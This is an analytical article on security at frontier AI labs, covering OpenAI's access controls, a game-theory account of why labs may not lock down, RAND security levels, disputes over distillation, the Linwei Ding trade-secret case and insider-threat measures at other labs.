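OpenAI has made only a short statement about model weights. It said on 26 August that it was "further controlling access" to them and restricting internet access from its research systems. Those are the right measures for the danger William Saunders described to the Senate in 2024. The company did not say how many people can access the weights now or how many could before.

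A passage in Brockman's essay comes closest to a published remedy for excessive access inside the company. He wrote that OpenAI's models continuously look for "overly privileged identities", meaning accounts with more access than they need, and that the company was investing in least privilege. A program can help find such accounts by comparing what each one may open with what it has used in the past year, but someone still has to decide what access each account needs.

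The tools for testing models may have benefited from the sprint, since research staff took part and the teams covered hundreds of systems. OpenAI hasn't listed the systems.

There is little public information about OpenAI's vetting of employees or its physical security. OpenAI's *Security* page lists nine posts from 4 August to 30 September 2026, and none has a title about employees' access, background checks or offices. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep some of this private, since publishing how often it searches for microphones would help anyone trying to hide one, but it has no similar reason to withhold the number of people who can open its most sensitive repositories.

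### What would show lasting change

Engineers keep writing new code, so a company that fixes a long list of flaws in a sprint can have just as many a year later. OpenAI hopes to avoid this by having agents repeat the process continuously. Its guide for other companies, the *Defense Factory playbook*, proposes six weeks of work to set the process up, and tells executives to pause lower-priority projects and demand evidence that fixes work.

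The playbook also suggests what to measure, but OpenAI has published only some of those measures for itself. It has given figures for the quality of findings and how often they reach the right team. On coverage, it says it examined more than 100 service areas, but not how many it has in total. It has published nothing on cost or, more importantly, on whether it now fixes vulnerabilities faster.

Time to fix would be the easiest of these to publish. The useful measure is the time from discovering a flaw to confirming the repair on live systems. The slowest cases matter more than the average because an attacker needs only one open flaw. If OpenAI fixed 95% of serious flaws within two days and left the rest open for six months, the average would still be only about 11 days.

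To address the complaint about insiders, OpenAI could publish how many accounts, including those used by automated programs, can read each category of sensitive material, without naming the projects. It could repeat the count every six months. A large fall that lasted through the next few model launches would be better evidence of tighter access than any statement about least privilege, because people ask for exceptions during launches.

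Outside auditors could examine what the company can't make public, but they would need access to permission records and freedom to publish their conclusions. The analysis of the July incident by METR and Redwood Research is a partial precedent, though its limited scope shows why an audit's terms matter.

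## The debate over spying on AI companies

The Reuters report of November 2026 drew little direct comment. Most outlets reprinted or summarised it, and neither Google nor Anthropic appears to have responded in public. Three weeks later, OpenAI repeated part of its defence almost word for word in a statement to the Financial Times, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). In October, officials had commented on the arrest of the OpenAI engineer. FBI director Kash Patel said then that protecting America's most advanced AI was a top counterintelligence priority, according to *Silicon Valley* (The Korea Daily, 2026).

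In its report, Reuters quoted a post by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue. He wrote that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even when the threat comes from America's greatest adversaries, AsiaOne reported.

### Why one company might not slow down alone

DePue's point can be described as a collective-action problem in which each company would tighten security if all the others did, but none wants to do it alone. In an invented example with two labs, a lab that tightens security loses 4 points from slower research. If it does so alone, it loses another 4 points of business to its faster rival. A thief who steals from either lab ends up competing with both, so each lab's security is worth 3 points to itself and 3 to the other.

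| | B locks down | B stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A locks down** | A +2, B +2 | A −5, B +7 |
| **A stays open** | A +7, B −5 | A 0, B 0 |

A and B each do better by staying open, whatever the other does. Both therefore stay open and get nothing, although they would each get 2 points if both locked down. A promise to lock down wouldn't be very reliable, because either could gain 5 points by breaking it. This is probably the best argument for a government standard that binds every lab.

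The problem disappears if a lab bears enough of the loss itself. A would lock down regardless of B if its own security were worth more than 8 points to it. OpenAI may have moved towards that view in 2025, when it reportedly sped up its restrictions after DeepSeek released a rival model. In September 2026 it also gave up a model release over safety concerns, so "can't" is too strong. But The New York Times reported that executives told two employees that tests had to keep to release dates, which is much like the reasoning DePue describes.

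A US standard wouldn't bind Chinese companies, so American labs would still lose some speed relative to them. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from stolen American work, which nobody has measured.

### The case for locking down the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, made the best-known case for a lockdown in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series he published that June. He argued that AI labs treated security as an afterthought while developing technology that could decide which country was the most powerful, and that they couldn't keep out a determined foreign state without their own government's help. He also argued that a lockdown would make AI development safer, because a country with a comfortable lead can stop to fix a dangerous model but may not dare to if a thief has erased the lead.

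Most of this debate uses a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scale to research methods, drawing on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. Each level adds to the measures below it.

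| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures for protecting methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intrusions on important computers |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers; protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Formal labels for sensitive documents; software that watches for unusual staff behaviour; no personal devices for research |
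| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Two people needed to open the most sensitive material; soundproof rooms; rules on foreign travel and on reporting relationships |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Government-style clearances; no remote work on protected methods; living quarters on site |

Employees complained that OpenAI's engineers could read about sensitive projects unrelated to their work. Limiting such sharing is a level 2 measure, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that measures at the first two levels impose a minimal burden. If the employees were right, OpenAI lacked something close to ordinary good practice, and the race with Google is a weak excuse for that. But level 2 requires only an informal habit of sharing less. Formal compartments enforced by software, which OpenAI's monorepo would have made hard to set up, belong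 to level 3, where the constraints become noticeable.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also help explain why methods are worth stealing. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief two years behind who stole everything the leader had learned since would need only an eighth as much computing power for the same performance.

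Companies may be unable to reach the top two levels without government help. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, argues that ordinary commercial background checks are inadequate against states that recruit employees or get their own people hired. Government clearance investigators examine a person's whole life, including anything a foreign intelligence service could exploit. Cleared staff could also read classified warnings about who is targeting their company.

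*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* proposes a partnership between companies and the state, but acknowledges that government involvement carries its own risks. Vetting will also miss some people. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Axios that guarding against every insider threat is nearly impossible for any company. That seems right, and it is a good reason to limit how much any one insider can access.

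### Where the labs stand on the scale

No leading lab appears to have published an independent audit against RAND's levels, so the available ratings are outsiders' estimates. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* put most labs at level 2 or 3 and estimated that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 blog post, puts the leading companies at roughly level 3. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, even the best current practice falls short of level 5. Nobody is likely to have reached it, since Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) released the first version of a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, only in May.

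Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's security should be rated below level 3. In July 2026, three researchers reached the company's main code repository within days. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates with more people and fewer scruples than that, so security for the code was probably below level 3 that month. William Saunders testified that hundreds of engineers could at times have taken the models. If he was right, security for the weights was also below level 3 at those times, because that level is supposed to cover insiders.

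The two ratings needn't match. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights. This would avoid much of the disruption to research. However, it would be the wrong choice against a state with plenty of chips, which would probably gain more from the methods.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is mildly reassuring, although companies don't always notice or disclose thefts. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access in April 2026 to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected organisations. Such access is much less serious than theft of the weights.

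### What secrecy costs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that the highest levels would change how labs do research. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, yet AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that the threat was real and that strong security was expensive, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense. People from intelligence agencies mostly thought shielded rooms were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted it.

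Secrecy also slows everyone outside the lab. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI systems on people's judgements of which behaviour is better. This became reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made chatbots much better at following instructions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use it as an example of a method that would have been very valuable to steal before publication. But it began as safety research, and other labs could build on it because it was published. Under a strict lockdown, companies would need a way to release methods that mainly make AI safer, and it isn't always obvious in advance which methods those are.

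Suspicion of foreign-born staff is a more immediate harm. Two days after the Justice Department announced the charge against the OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, the conservative site HotAir published Sexton's commentary *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (2026). According to Bhutia's *Espionage Comes For AI*, former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said on a podcast that he was "90 percent" certain China had spies inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

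Coxon could well be right, since both companies are obvious targets and employ thousands of people. But his estimate doesn't help anyone find the spies. Suppose three of a company's 2,000 foreign-born employees are spies, and the company uses a screening method that catches 90% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The screening would flag about 100 innocent people along with two or three spies. The company would have to investigate them all, and some of its best researchers would probably leave.

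Nationality is also an unreliable guide to loyalty. Bhutia recalls that in 2019 US prosecutors accused two former Twitter employees of spying for Saudi Arabia. One of them, Ahmad Abouammo, was an American citizen, and a jury convicted him in 2022. Clearances would make the problem worse for a lab, because the US government normally grants them only to citizens. Least privilege is fairer because it applies to everybody and doesn't require managers to guess who is disloyal.

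Rules that keep information from spies can also keep it from people who check whether AI is safe. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, connected OpenAI's dismissals that autumn to the future of independent testing. The conflict can be avoided. RAND's second level includes protection for whistleblowers, and OpenAI let outside investigators examine the Hugging Face incident, though under terms it helped set. People who want labs locked down ought to want a guaranteed way for outsiders to examine them too, since a locked-down lab would otherwise be even harder to check.

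### Hiring, publication and distillation

A competitor can get much of a lab's knowledge without spying. It can hire the lab's researchers, for example, because California courts generally won't enforce agreements that bar people from joining a rival. Researchers who move aren't allowed to take documents, but they still know which experiments failed. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Meta recruited several OpenAI researchers in 2025.

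Competitors don't need to steal everything, because they can also read published papers and, with good researchers and enough equipment, discover things for themselves. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, DeepSeek's models of late 2024 and early 2025 matched leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power, at least partly because of better methods. DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million covered only the final run, and outside analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

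Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, has caused the loudest dispute. In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

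On 8 September three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, in an advisory (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Reuters then reported disagreement over how much distillation matters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). An unnamed US official said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competitors.

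Each side has an obvious reason to favour its own answer, since the official's view makes Chinese progress look borrowed and the developers' associates would naturally prefer it to look earned. American labs could test this by restricting what their models reveal and seeing whether the gap widens. If it did, distillation would have accounted for much of the Chinese progress.

The answer matters for a lockdown because most of the measures in RAND's table would do little about distillation. But a distiller can copy only what a model's users can see, whereas a thief inside the company could steal an unreleased model and find out which training methods failed. Spying is therefore probably a bigger threat than distillation to a lab's future models, but a smaller one to the models already on sale.

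There is little good evidence on how much spying takes place. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the security company CrowdStrike had linked Chinese hackers to more than 58% of targeted state-sponsored attacks on technology companies. This figure is a share of the attacks CrowdStrike attributed to states, so it doesn't measure how many succeeded or what the hackers took. CrowdStrike also sells protection against such attacks.

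### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

The best-documented theft of AI secrets happened at Google. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined the company in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to evidence described in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files described the chips and software Google uses to train large models. Meanwhile, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. He then founded his own company and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's technology.

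According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted material into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them. Google found these uploads only after he had resigned in December 2023.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that a Chinese company isn't the same as the Chinese state. Chhabria let the theft convictions stand.

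Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, with a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). In October the US government imposed sanctions on Ding's company, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three investment entities linked to it. China Money Network's account of the sanctions mentions the espionage convictions but omits that the judge had overturned them. Ding is appealing against the remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

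Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge described Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding still took thousands of pages over nearly a year, which reflects poorly on Google, and a professional would presumably have done better. His sentence may also be too short to deter someone who expects to found a valuable company with stolen plans.

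In at least one other Google case, prosecutors accused three Iranian nationals, two of them former Google employees, of conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology companies, The Hacker News reported. These are allegations, but together with Ding's convictions they suggest that insider theft is not unique to OpenAI.

### How other labs guard against insiders and states

The weaknesses of 2024 seem to have been common across the industry. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, spoke to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs that year. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told The Washington Times (2024) that staff were taking their laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work. To protect its sources, Gladstone wouldn't say which lab had which problem, so its findings don't show whether OpenAI was worse than the others.

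The Wall Street Journal reported that by October 2026 OpenAI had warned employees about spies who might offer them money for secrets, seduce them or listen in on them in cafés, according to dpa-AFX's *Presse* (2026). OpenAI also advised them not to wear the company's logo outside and to wipe whiteboards in case somebody had recruited the cleaners. Other leading AI companies give their employees similar warnings.

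The Korea Daily's summary of the same report adds that Anthropic requires several employees to authorise access to core datasets. Since 2018, Google has used an AI system called Facade to look for suspicious patterns in what staff do and which documents they open. The summary gets the arrested OpenAI engineer's name and age wrong, so its other details deserve some caution. Facade was therefore already in use when Ding made his uploads, and either it missed them or nobody acted on what it found. Anthropic's rule might have worked better against someone like Ding, because he would have needed a colleague's approval, but a company can't require that for every document an engineer reads.

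The labs have also hired people who used to catch spies. Constantin's account of the Financial Times report says that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and that in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Anthropic has hired from US intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. The press reported these measures, citing a source familiar with each company's plans, so a lab that seems to do less may only have disclosed less.

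Published policies allow a somewhat better comparison. Anthropic's safety policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), set a standard meant to protect model weights from criminals, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state hackers who use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard did not cover states that design new attacks specifically for Anthropic, and the company said it expected to need a higher standard later. Google DeepMind's framework recommends security roughly equivalent to RAND's levels 2 to 4, with level 4 reserved for AI that can do AI research largely without people. But these are recommendations, and the framework gives outsiders no way to check whether Google follows them.

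Anthropic had to describe the threat to investors before it listed its shares in November 2026. It said in a filing that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to try. It also warned that states and competitors could put pressure on employees after they joined. The statement about past applicants is stronger evidence than the warnings, because companies tend to disclose every risk they can think of, whereas this had already happened. US securities law also penalises companies that mislead investors.
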